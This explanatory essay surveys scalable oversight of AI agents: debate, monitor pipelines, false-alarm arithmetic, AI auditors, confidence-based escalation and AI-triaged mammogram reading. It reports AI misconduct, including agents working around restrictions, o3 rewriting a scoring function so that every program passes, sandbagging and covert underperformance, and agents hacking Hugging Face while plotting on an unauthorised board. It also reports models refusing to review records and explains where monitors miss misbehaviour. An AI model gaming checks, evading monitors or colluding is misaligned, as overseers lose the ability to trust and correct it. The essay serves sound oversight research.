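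These results come from older models, non-experts and simple kinds of help, so they don't show that a long debate would fail. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing every method with a baseline in which a model gives its own answer and an argument for it, because people already have this kind of help. They knew of no published test in which a method had beaten this baseline with human judges and a leading model. Their result also fits a review of 106 earlier experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

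Both studies suggest giving reviewers evidence without a verdict where possible. This is easy when reviewers are rating sentences from a chatbot, but much harder when they already know what the AI concluded, for instance because it has finished the work and is asking for approval.

### Work that doesn't split into checkable parts

A judge who assesses every part of a piece of work correctly may still be unable to assess the whole. Bowkis, Irving and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make this argument about using AI agents to research whether the next AI system is safe. That research has to end in an overall estimate of the risk, and they argue that neither debate nor decomposition can yet make that estimate reliable.

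Even when a hard question is broken into smaller ones, some of those still require judgment, such as how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a much larger one. Experts disagree about such questions, while existing methods rely on one person being able to answer each of them correctly. Breaking up the question can still help if the parts are easier than the whole, but nobody has measured how often that is true in safety research.

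Combining the answers is also a problem, because different pieces of evidence can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten studies look for dangerous behaviour in a system that has it, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them miss it, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. Checking each study separately won't reveal this. Debate normally breaks a claim into steps of a logical argument, and has no established way to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

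AI systems that do research may make the problem worse because copies of one model, like AI raters, are likely to share blind spots. They also make mistakes that human reviewers don't expect, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in AI safety research an error could go unnoticed until a dangerous system is released.

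Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check. A second agent would try to predict the original findings from those studies alone, and its success would show how much information the studies had kept. This would leave fewer hidden connections to find, but it wouldn't reveal an assumption that all the original research shared. The argument as a whole gives reason for doubt but doesn't prove that oversight must fail. It applies much less to work such as code, where people can run tests and correct mistakes after release.

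### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Irving had left the AI Security Institute to become chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to align superintelligence. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that aligning superintelligence is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

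Yudkowsky had explained his pessimism in the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that human raters make predictable mistakes, so a powerful system that learns from their approval will learn to exploit them. People can't check plans whose consequences they don't understand. Setting two AIs against each other stops working if they become capable enough to predict each other and cooperate. If the first serious failure kills everyone, nobody can learn from it. The experiments in which people approved more wrong answers after training support the claim about raters. Cooperation between debaters is more speculative, since each earns its reward by defeating the other.

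Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that any existing method would keep working for superintelligence. He called the laboratories' mixture of methods "very dicey". But he thinks researchers can identify particular obstacles and work on them. One such obstacle, obfuscated arguments, first appeared in an experiment with people. Researchers then described it mathematically and can now test new rules against that description. Resolution plans to automate much of this work, because a computer can check a proof even when people can't easily follow it. Irving also wants governments and companies to slow AI development, partly because a safe training method might be two to ten times slower than an unsafe one.

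Irving and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether people can find methods that work before they need them. An advantage of Irving's approach is that others can check its progress, and repeated failures would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view. But a proof only shows that a method works if certain assumptions hold. Someone still has to judge whether real AI systems and human judges meet those assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgment to be unreliable on that kind of question.

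### What companies use

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no leading company is documented as using protocols such as debate or amplification in production. They mention this in passing and don't describe a search for examples, and companies keep many details of their training secret. Their statement is therefore good evidence that no company has publicly shown these protocols working at scale, but weaker evidence that no company uses them.

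Whether laboratories already use scalable oversight depends partly on what counts as scalable oversight. Anthropic has used AI critiques and ratings in training since its 2022 work on constitutional AI. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in 2024, it said it was starting to add similar models to the process people use to label its training data. Irving believes laboratories have trained models against their own critiques since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, though he hasn't worked at one during that time and isn't certain. He expects this kind of training to break down eventually on tasks that are hard to verify.

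Most assistance in use is simple. Models grade answers against written rules, criticise drafts and review code, while people write the rules and check some of the verdicts. Jain and colleagues say human judgments still help to train and test AI raters. These arrangements reduce how much people have to check, but in most of them the AI makes the difficult judgment itself, whereas debate and decomposition are meant to leave it to a person.

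## How can a few people supervise thousands of running agents?

Even with simple AI assistance, a person still has to check something for every output. That becomes impractical with agents, which are models that work through long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A company can run thousands of agents at once, and each leaves a record of everything it wrote and did.

By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to the company's own study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The ratio excludes agents that run with nobody directing them, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, so the full ratio is higher.

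*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents directed by employees spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If they never had to wait and had enough work, they could produce five times as much in the same time, which would give people five times as much to check.

People already can't read everything their agents write. Non-technical staff would need about half their work week to do so. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates the reading time at 12 hours a week in marketing, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is about two and a half times the number of hours in a week. At the assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, an engineer's or researcher's agents write about 6.4 million words a week.

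Reading everything the agents produce would be a poor use of time, because much of it is intermediate work and an engineer can often test the result instead. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent does no harm while it waits for permission, but a company tired of waiting may let its agents go ahead without asking.

Agents' requests don't reliably show what needs attention. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children, because a child who wants a juice box opened can sound as desperate as one who is bleeding. In response, employees have built tools to manage their agents, including an agent that sorts other agents' requests. The share of sessions spent on this kind of work rose from 10% to 22%.

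### A monitor reads everything and people read the alerts

Usually, a monitor, which is itself a model, reads every record and flags the suspicious ones, and people review only those. This is a form of escalation and, as with routing, people never see the cases the monitor misses.

OpenAI described such a system in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026). Its monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. It read the full conversation, the commands the agent ran and the reasoning the agent wrote before acting. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. OpenAI found agents working around restrictions, usually to finish the task a user had set, but found no sabotage or scheming.

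The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, along with cases they had missed. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so the comparison provides little evidence about misbehaviour that an agent has concealed from both the employee and the monitor. OpenAI used its most capable model as the monitor because a stronger model catches more. But if that model were deceptive, the monitor might be too, so OpenAI also has other models, including older ones, read the same records.

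A review that starts half an hour later can limit the damage but can't prevent it. For risky actions, OpenAI therefore added a check that comes first. Its coding agents normally work in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files they can change and blocks access to the internet. An agent that needs to do something outside the sandbox used to ask the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that decides instead. They illustrate it with 10,000 actions:

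| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing agent | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewing agent | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The user answers three questions instead of 720, which matters because people who face constant requests often approve them without thinking or turn the checks off. But a high approval rate shows only that the reviewing agent is convenient. To measure safety, OpenAI tested it on artificial cases. It stopped 99.3% of the cases where hidden instructions in a file or web page were meant to take over the working agent, but only 90.3% of those where an overeager agent went beyond what the user wanted. The reviewing agent never sees what happens inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking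 request.

An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows the whole run. It can pause the agent and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested the new safeguards on situations where an agent had previously misbehaved. They caught considerably more misbehavior than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. The test covered only kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about.

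### Traffic that nobody reads

A monitor can't flag records it never receives. If a fleet of agents produces 10 million records and the monitor reads 99.9% of them, 10,000 go unread. OpenAI's unread records come mainly from custom and local setups, so they may differ from the rest in important ways.

Anthropic had a much larger gap. Its filters for requests related to biological weapons didn't run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access. A single setting had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody received an alert. Anthropic later had a model scan the conversations it had kept, and people read 62 of those it flagged. They found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

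The broken filters raised no alerts, but working filters would also have raised none if nobody had misused the models. Developers can catch this kind of failure by regularly planting a harmless test case that should trigger an alert. Outsiders have no such test and depend on what the company reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish measures of how well they oversee their agents. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company.

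### Reviewing every code change

Software companies already review code before accepting it, so this is a convenient time to check an agent's work. At OpenAI, a model now reviews every change to the company's internal code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) found in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the model did better when it could search the whole codebase and run programs than when it saw only the changed lines.

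The team chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that is often wrong. A comment is worth making if its expected value is positive:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a review comment takes ten minutes to check, fixing the bug now would save an hour later, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes by distracting the developer. The comment is then worth making only if it has at least a 37.5% chance of being correct. If fixing the bug now would save 1,000 minutes, the required chance falls to about 3%. A reviewer that uses the same threshold everywhere will therefore comment too often on a personal notebook or too rarely on a payment system. OpenAI lets developers change its reviewer's instructions for each project.

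A code reviewer that suits developers would make a poor grader in training. A training grader, which rewards a model for good code, can raise many false alarms because no person has to read them. It may also have extra information about what the code should do, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer intended.

Developers seem to like the system. More than 80% of their reactions to its comments were positive, but that counts only the developers who reacted. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of comments, which is more informative, although an author may follow bad advice or ignore good advice. Neither figure measures the bugs that the system missed. OpenAI also saw fewer accepted changes that later needed a bug fix, which is a more direct measure of the system's usefulness, but it didn't publish the number.

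In a talk on the same system, Trębacz (2025) described several comments that seemed wrong but turned out to be right after an hour of investigation. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade the comments also found it hard to judge code they didn't maintain. People who review a monitor's alerts will have the same difficulty, since most of the records will come from someone else's project.

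The model that reviews the code also writes much of it. Authors acted on 46% of its comments on code written entirely by agents, compared with 53% for code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer still works on its own model's code. The comparison can't reveal bugs that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing. In another test, the reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code, but cutting its computing budget hurt its performance more on AI-written code than on human-written code.

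### The arithmetic of false alarms

A bad code change is common enough that a reviewer's comments are often right. Serious misbehaviour by agents is much rarer, and that makes even an accurate monitor produce mostly false alarms. The share of alerts that are real is

real share = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of records that are bad, c is the share of bad records the monitor catches, and f is the false-alarm rate, or the share of innocent records it flags.

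Suppose a company's agents produce 10 million records a month, of which 100 are bad. A monitor that catches 90 of them and has a false-alarm rate of 1% will also flag about 100,000 harmless records, so only about one alert in 1,100 is real. Reviewing the false alarms at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours.

The table shows the result for other false-alarm rates, counting 120 hours of reviewing a month for each person.

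| False-alarm rate | False alarms a month | Hours of review | Reviewers needed | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 83,333 | 694 | 1 in 5,557 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 16,667 | 139 | 1 in 1,112 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,667 | 14 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.035% | 3,500 | 583 | 5 | 1 in 40 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 167 | 1 or 2 | 1 in 12 |

A team of five could therefore handle a false-alarm rate of about 0.035%, or one harmless record in roughly 2,900. The table assumes the monitor catches 90 bad records at every false-alarm rate. In practice, developers usually lower that rate by flagging only the most suspicious records, so the monitor misses more bad ones.

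A second monitor can reduce the number of alerts people review by filtering those from the first. If it reads the roughly 100,000 alerts and passes on 3% of the false ones and 90% of the real ones, people receive about 3,000 false alarms and 81 real cases. Five reviewers can handle that, but nine more real cases are missed. However, similar models tend to flag the same innocent behaviour. If the second monitor passes on 20% of the false alarms for this reason, people receive about 20,000 of them and 28 reviewers are needed.

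Ranking alerts by severity lets a small team start with the cases that could do the most harm, and OpenAI uses its reviewers' time this way. The approach works if the monitor rates severity accurately. The least urgent alerts may never reach a person, so the company should have people read a random sample of them, along with a sample of records that raised no alert.

### How accurate are AI auditors?

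*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured how well current models do the monitor's job. It used records from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of agents working on METR's benchmark tasks. People had already labelled the misbehaviour in these records. Some agents had cheated to get a better score (reward hacking), and others had hidden their abilities (sandbagging).

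When Hall and Thompson allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. That would be a good result for a few hundred records, but in the fleet of 10 million, the same false-alarm rate would require almost 700 reviewers. The rate could be quite different on ordinary office work than on benchmark tasks, so a company has to measure its own.

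Cases were easiest for the auditors when the agent explained what it was doing. In one, OpenAI's o3 model changed the function that scored its program so that every program would pass, and wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would accept anything it submitted. Every auditor recognised this as cheating. An agent that did not write down its plan would be harder to catch.

The sandbagging cases are also somewhat artificial, because researchers typically produced them by telling a model to do badly and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its monitors had mostly missed a model doing worse work on some tasks without saying so.

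Two of the newest models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the records at all. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have solved this, but they kept METR's original wording so they could compare results. A company that replaces its monitor with a newer model should therefore count refusals before relying on it, because refused records go unchecked.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested don't seem suitable where a company has to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second use works because known error rates can correct the count:

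true share = (flagged share − f) / (c − f)

If an auditor with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a catch rate of 80% flags 12.5% of records, the true share of bad records is (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05), or 10%. This correction is unreliable when misbehaviour is rare. With 100 bad records in 10 million, the auditor would flag 5.00075% of records, compared with 5% if there were none. Nobody can measure a false-alarm rate precisely enough to tell these apart. AI auditors can therefore show that agents cut corners on one task in ten, but they can't establish the rate of misbehaviour that occurs once in 100,000 tasks.

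### When an alert is too long to read

Some records are so long that reviewing just one would take a person more than a working week. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk and Cotra, who work for METR, and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

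The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each had only a million tokens, one person reading at the speed assumed in Anthropic's study would need about 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, and that they used an estimated $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. That is about $300 per transcript, much less than 50 hours of an expert's time would cost. At that price, reviewing the fleet's 10 million records would cost about $3 billion a month. Ordinary records are much shorter and would cost less to review, but a company could still afford this depth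 of review for only a small number of suspicious cases.

The investigators warned that their AI analysts might have made mistakes that nobody caught, and that the analysts' biases had probably influenced their own impressions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that did the analysis, often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators also said that their method would not have protected them if the analysts had been deceptive. That matters more here than in most investigations because the same developer made both the analyst model and the agents under investigation.

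Semafor reports a case in which a second AI analyst made a review worse. The first analyst failed to state clearly that an agent's action was malicious. The second suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", which was an unauthorised message board where the agents under investigation were plotting with one another.

AI raters have biases on short answers too, but a person can reread a short answer. With a transcript of a million tokens, the reviewer sees mainly what the AI analyst selected. If the analyst quotes the passage behind every claim and says where to find it, a person can confirm in a few minutes that the agent did what the analyst says. It is much harder to confirm that the analyst left nothing out. One way is to give the same transcript to two analysts, one told to look for misconduct and the other for innocent explanations,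 and have a person read the passages they dispute. Like debate, this method misses anything that both sides overlook.

### Responsibility inside a team of agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, but their teammates may not be reliable as extra reviewers. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that teams can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member assumes that another will deal with a problem. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems.

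Naming one agent as the safety lead helped, as did having the coordinating agent publish a safety specification. A safety lead makes it clear who has to do the checking, and a specification makes it clear what has to be checked. Giving the agents a group chat or having them criticise one another's work didn't reliably help, and more conversation doesn't by itself make either of these things clear.

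These changes add no work for the people supervising a fleet, because they are made in the agents' instructions. They also make review easier. If a team has a safety lead, a person can start with that agent's record and see which problems were reported to it and what it did. But the lead is also a model and may miss the same problems as the rest of the team.

Teams of agents are also harder to monitor. Suppose one agent notices that a test is failing and tells a second, which assumes that a third has fixed it. Each agent's record looks reasonable alone, so only a monitor that reads all three together can catch the mistake. If the monitor reads each record separately, a low number of alerts may mean that the team's mistakes are spread across several agents.

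### A model trained for oversight

The monitors described so far are general-purpose models instructed to look for misbehaviour. Transluce, which develops tools for analysing AI agents, has proposed training a model specifically to answer questions about other models (Steinhardt, 2026, *Foundation Models for Oversight*). If someone asked whether a model does worse when it believes it is being tested, the specially trained model would turn the question into a short computer program, find cases that satisfy it, and give both to a person, who could run the program to confirm the answer.

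Steinhardt's example is a test for sandbagging. The program generates 20 tasks of a given kind and has the model attempt each one twice, once labeled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. Another model rates the technical skill of every answer from 0 to 10. If the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program counts the model as sandbagging on that kind of task. The assistant would search for kinds of task on which this happens.

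Transluce would first train the assistant to predict the results of a large number of such programs, many based on experiments in published papers. The programs could change the model's input, its internal activity or its training. Running a program gives the correct result, so nobody has to label anything. Further training would reward the assistant for solving harder oversight tasks, and a last stage would teach it to handle questions in ordinary language.

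Steinhardt argues that this kind of training data can never be wrong. That is true of the program's result, but the program may not measure what the person wanted to know. In the sandbagging example, the result depends on another model's ratings, and a rater that disliked the style of the labelled answers would produce a gap even without sandbagging. The plan also depends on the hypothesis that every well-defined oversight question can be posed as a prediction about a program's output. Steinhardt supports this with a range of examples, but they don't show that it holds for questions nobody has thought to ask yet.

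The proposal dates from July 2026, and Transluce intends to build the assistant in stages that would show early whether the approach works. If it does, people could read a program of a dozen lines and decide whether it tests the right thing, instead of trying to read 6.4 million words a week. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so finding one of the model's bad tendencies could warn the developer about all of those agents. A tendency that appears only after days of work on a real project would be harder to reproduce in a short program, and people would still need the agents' records to find it.

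## How much checking do high stakes require?

In high-stakes work, most of the harm can come from errors that are too rare to show up in an average. A company that lets an agent approve payments or renew prescriptions has to decide how much evidence it needs before people stop checking every case, and which cases they should keep checking.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a company compares two agents that handle refunds. Agent A makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases, and each costs $10. Agent B makes only ten mistakes in 10,000 cases. Nine of them cost $10, but the tenth sends $1 million to a fraudster. The expected harm per case is the probability of each kind of error multiplied by its cost, added together:

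A: 0.01 × $10 = $0.10

B: 0.0009 × $10 + 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = about $100

Agent B is more accurate (99.9% against 99%) but about a thousand times as harmful. A test of 1,000 cases would probably make B look better, because the million-dollar error has only about a 10% chance of appearing.

### The rule of three

A test that finds no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that n independent checks all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

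(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean checks are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. The table shows how many clean checks a stronger claim needs, and what they cost if an expert spends 20 minutes on each at $100 an hour.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean checks needed | Expert time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 300 | 100 hours | $10,000 |
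| Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 hours | $100,000 |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 hours | $1 million |
| Under 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 million hours | $100 million |

One failure in the sample raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so a claim of under 1 in 10,000 then needs about 47,000 checks. A developer who fixes the fault or replaces the model has to restart the count, because the earlier checks were of a different system.

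The checks must also represent the cases the system will meet, and the reviewer has to recognise a failure when it occurs. If reviewers notice only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If no person can judge the work unaided, nobody knows what share of failures reviewers notice, and a clean record is very little evidence that failures are rare. Prediction-powered inference reduces the number of expert labels needed, but it won't help much if the AI rater overlooks the same rare failures.

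### Which cases to review

Few companies can afford 30,000 expert checks for each new version of a model, so most will have to keep people reviewing some cases. A simple rule is to review a case if

probability of error × harm prevented > cost of review

The harm prevented is the harm the error would do, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer catches it in time.

Suppose an agent files expense claims and puts 5% of them in the wrong category. Correcting a mistake later costs $10, and reviewing a claim costs $3. Even a perfect reviewer would avoid an average of only $0.50 in correction costs per claim, so the company should let the agent file claims without review and correct mistakes as they come up. Review would be worthwhile only if the agent got more than 30% of claims wrong.

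Now suppose the agent wants to delete a customer database that has no backup. The deletion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a mistake, and a mistake would cost $500,000. An engineer could check it in an hour, at a cost of $100, and would catch four mistakes in five. The check prevents 0.001 × $500,000 × 0.8 = $400 of expected harm, which is four times its cost. Skipping it would make sense only if the chance of a mistake were below 1 in 4,000, and by the rule of three the company would need about 12,000 checks with no mistakes found to be confident of that.

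Making the action reversible may be cheaper than reviewing it. If the company keeps a backup for a month and restoring it costs $2,000, the expected harm that review prevents falls to $1.60, and the engineer can work on something else instead of reviewing.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* sorts deployments in a similar way. The survey puts healthcare, critical infrastructure and legal systems in its top tier because failures there can do irreversible harm. Its next tier covers uses such as code deployment, where the harm is serious but recoverable. That is a reasonable starting point, but one agent can take both kinds of action. A hospital agent that sends appointment reminders and changes drug doses needs a separate decision about how much checking each task requires.

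The rule works only if its inputs are accurate. Companies pay for reviews, but patients or customers often bear the harm, so a company that counts only its own losses will review too little. The cost of review should include delay and the time people spend on false alarms. The rule also uses a fixed chance that the reviewer catches an error, but that chance may fall as people review more cases. The probability of error in a particular case is the hardest input to obtain, because an AI system's own confidence can be badly wrong.

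### Escalation with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to turn a model's confidence into an escalation rule with a statistical guarantee. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers or summaries people would prefer. On one set of chatbot answers, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual rate of agreement with people was about 22 percentage points. The gap fell to under 10 points when GPT-4 judged each pair five times, each time after seeing examples of a different person's choices, and the researchers averaged the results.

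They then set a confidence threshold for accepting the model's verdict. Using 500 comparisons that people had already judged, they began with a very strict threshold and lowered it in steps. At each step, they counted the accepted verdicts that disagreed with people's and calculated an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, using an exact version of the reasoning behind the rule of three. They stopped before the bound exceeded the limit they had set. If a cheap model wasn't confident enough, the comparison went to a stronger one, and if the strongest wasn't confident enough either, the system gave no verdict.

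GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% agreement. Their system gave a verdict on 63% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, just over the 90% they had designed it for. When they instead used GPT-4 with the lowest threshold that met the target on the 500 comparisons, with no allowance for chance, it succeeded only 54% of the time. People also disagreed with each other more on the comparisons that the system declined to judge.

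An 85% agreement target is far below what high stakes require. At the researchers' 90% confidence level, n comparisons with no disagreements put an upper bound of about 2.3/n on the disagreement rate, so 500 comparisons can't establish a rate below about 0.46%. Establishing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 23,000 comparisons with no disagreements. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the majority of raters, who can be wrong, and it counts every disagreement equally, however serious.

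It also assumes that the cases in deployment come from the same population as the calibration cases. Suppose 90% of the cases a system accepts are routine, with a 2% error rate, and 10% are unusual, with a 20% error rate. The overall error rate is 3.8%. If a new group of customers raises the share of unusual cases to half, the error rate becomes 11%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. A model update, a change in policy or an attacker who learns what gets through can also raise the error rate. So can over-optimisation, if a developer trains a model against the judge. People who see only escalated cases won't notice any of this, so they should also check a random sample of the accepted ones.

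Jung and colleagues tested a mild version of the problem by calibrating the system on answers from one group of chatbots and testing it on answers from another. The system still met its target more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging for a developer who adds another chatbot to a comparison, but it is weak evidence that the system would do as well against an attacker or on a new kind of task.

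Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid the assumption by adjusting the system's caution after every action. An agent proposes several actions, one of which is a safe fallback such as doing nothing. Weaker models, the overseers, score each action, and the system adds up how far their scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

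usefulness to the agent − λ × total difference

The system falls back more often when λ is larger. After each action, λ changes by η × (loss − target), where the loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With η at 0.3 and a target of 5%, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one, so the harm rate settles at or below one in 20, even if the cases change or an adversary chooses them.

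The researchers tested this on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each problem, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, with only four random files from the project for context.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
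|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but with the 5% target the system gained only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that separate the minimal patches from the most thorough ones. When the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through, the method stayed within about two points of the target, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold went well above it.

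Instead of an assumption about the data, the method needs feedback on whether each action did harm. The researchers had this feedback because they had planted the flaws. A company may not discover a security flaw for months, and Overman and Bayati show that delays and random errors in the feedback weaken the guarantee. The method also needs a harmless fallback, which medicine often lacks, since refusing to renew a heart drug can hurt the patient. Most importantly, it learns to be careful by letting harm happen. The researchers accept that it isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement checks on individual actions.

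### Reporting reliability, review and cost together

A guarantee on the verdicts a model accepts doesn't tell a company how well the whole arrangement works, including the people who review the rest. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, present a test for this called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). The company sets a target for reliability, and the test looks for the cheapest review policy that meets it:

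reliability = share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × accuracy of review

cost per case = cost of running the agent + share reviewed × cost of a review

The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, applied it to 16 AI systems that audited hospital records. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence score, and cases below a confidence threshold counted as referred to a clinician. The researchers chose the threshold on 375 cases, then tested it unchanged on another 375. A system passed only if the 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability met the 76% target.

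| System | Accuracy alone | Cases needing review | Reliability (lower bound) | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% (82.6%) | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% (79.7%) | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% (72.5%) | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% (90.0%) | Only with full review |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5's confidence levels better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. If a run costs $2 and a review $50, a case costs on average $16.80 with Sonnet 5 and $21.60 with GPT-5.4. GLM-5.2 was among the most accurate systems but failed because its estimate met the target by too small a margin to rule out luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only five different confidence levels, and no usable threshold between them met the target.

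No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would be right 90% of the time, which means that no policy could exceed 90% reliability. They report that reviewers must be right at least 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 to pass, and at least 81% for GPT-5.4. Real reviewers may well do worse than 90%, since they receive the cases that were hard for the agent.

The target was low for medical work, and raising it removes most of the saving. At 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to review. The study also counted all wrong verdicts equally. READY lets a company add a limit on severe errors, such as a maximum probability of a particular disaster or a cap on the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Agent B from the refund example could meet the reliability target but exceed that limit, though estimating its risk of severe errors would require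 enough cases to observe rare disasters.

### Mammograms: one radiologist or two

Breast screening provides the best evidence that AI can safely decide how much checking people do. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. Many countries are short of radiologists, and the second reading finds about one more cancer for every 2,300 women screened.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* describes how the Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which scans needed a second reader. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the score, and on scans scoring 8 or more the software also marked suspicious areas. Only radiologists with over two years'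 experience in breast imaging could read alone.

In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers were in scans with a score of 10. If the cancers that only a second reader finds follow the same pattern, second readings would find one extra cancer per 260 scans in that group and one per 17,000 in the rest. In that case, the escalation rule clearly supports using second readings on the top tenth of scans.

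*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this procedure or to ordinary double reading. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the double-reading group. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, and false positives did not increase significantly.

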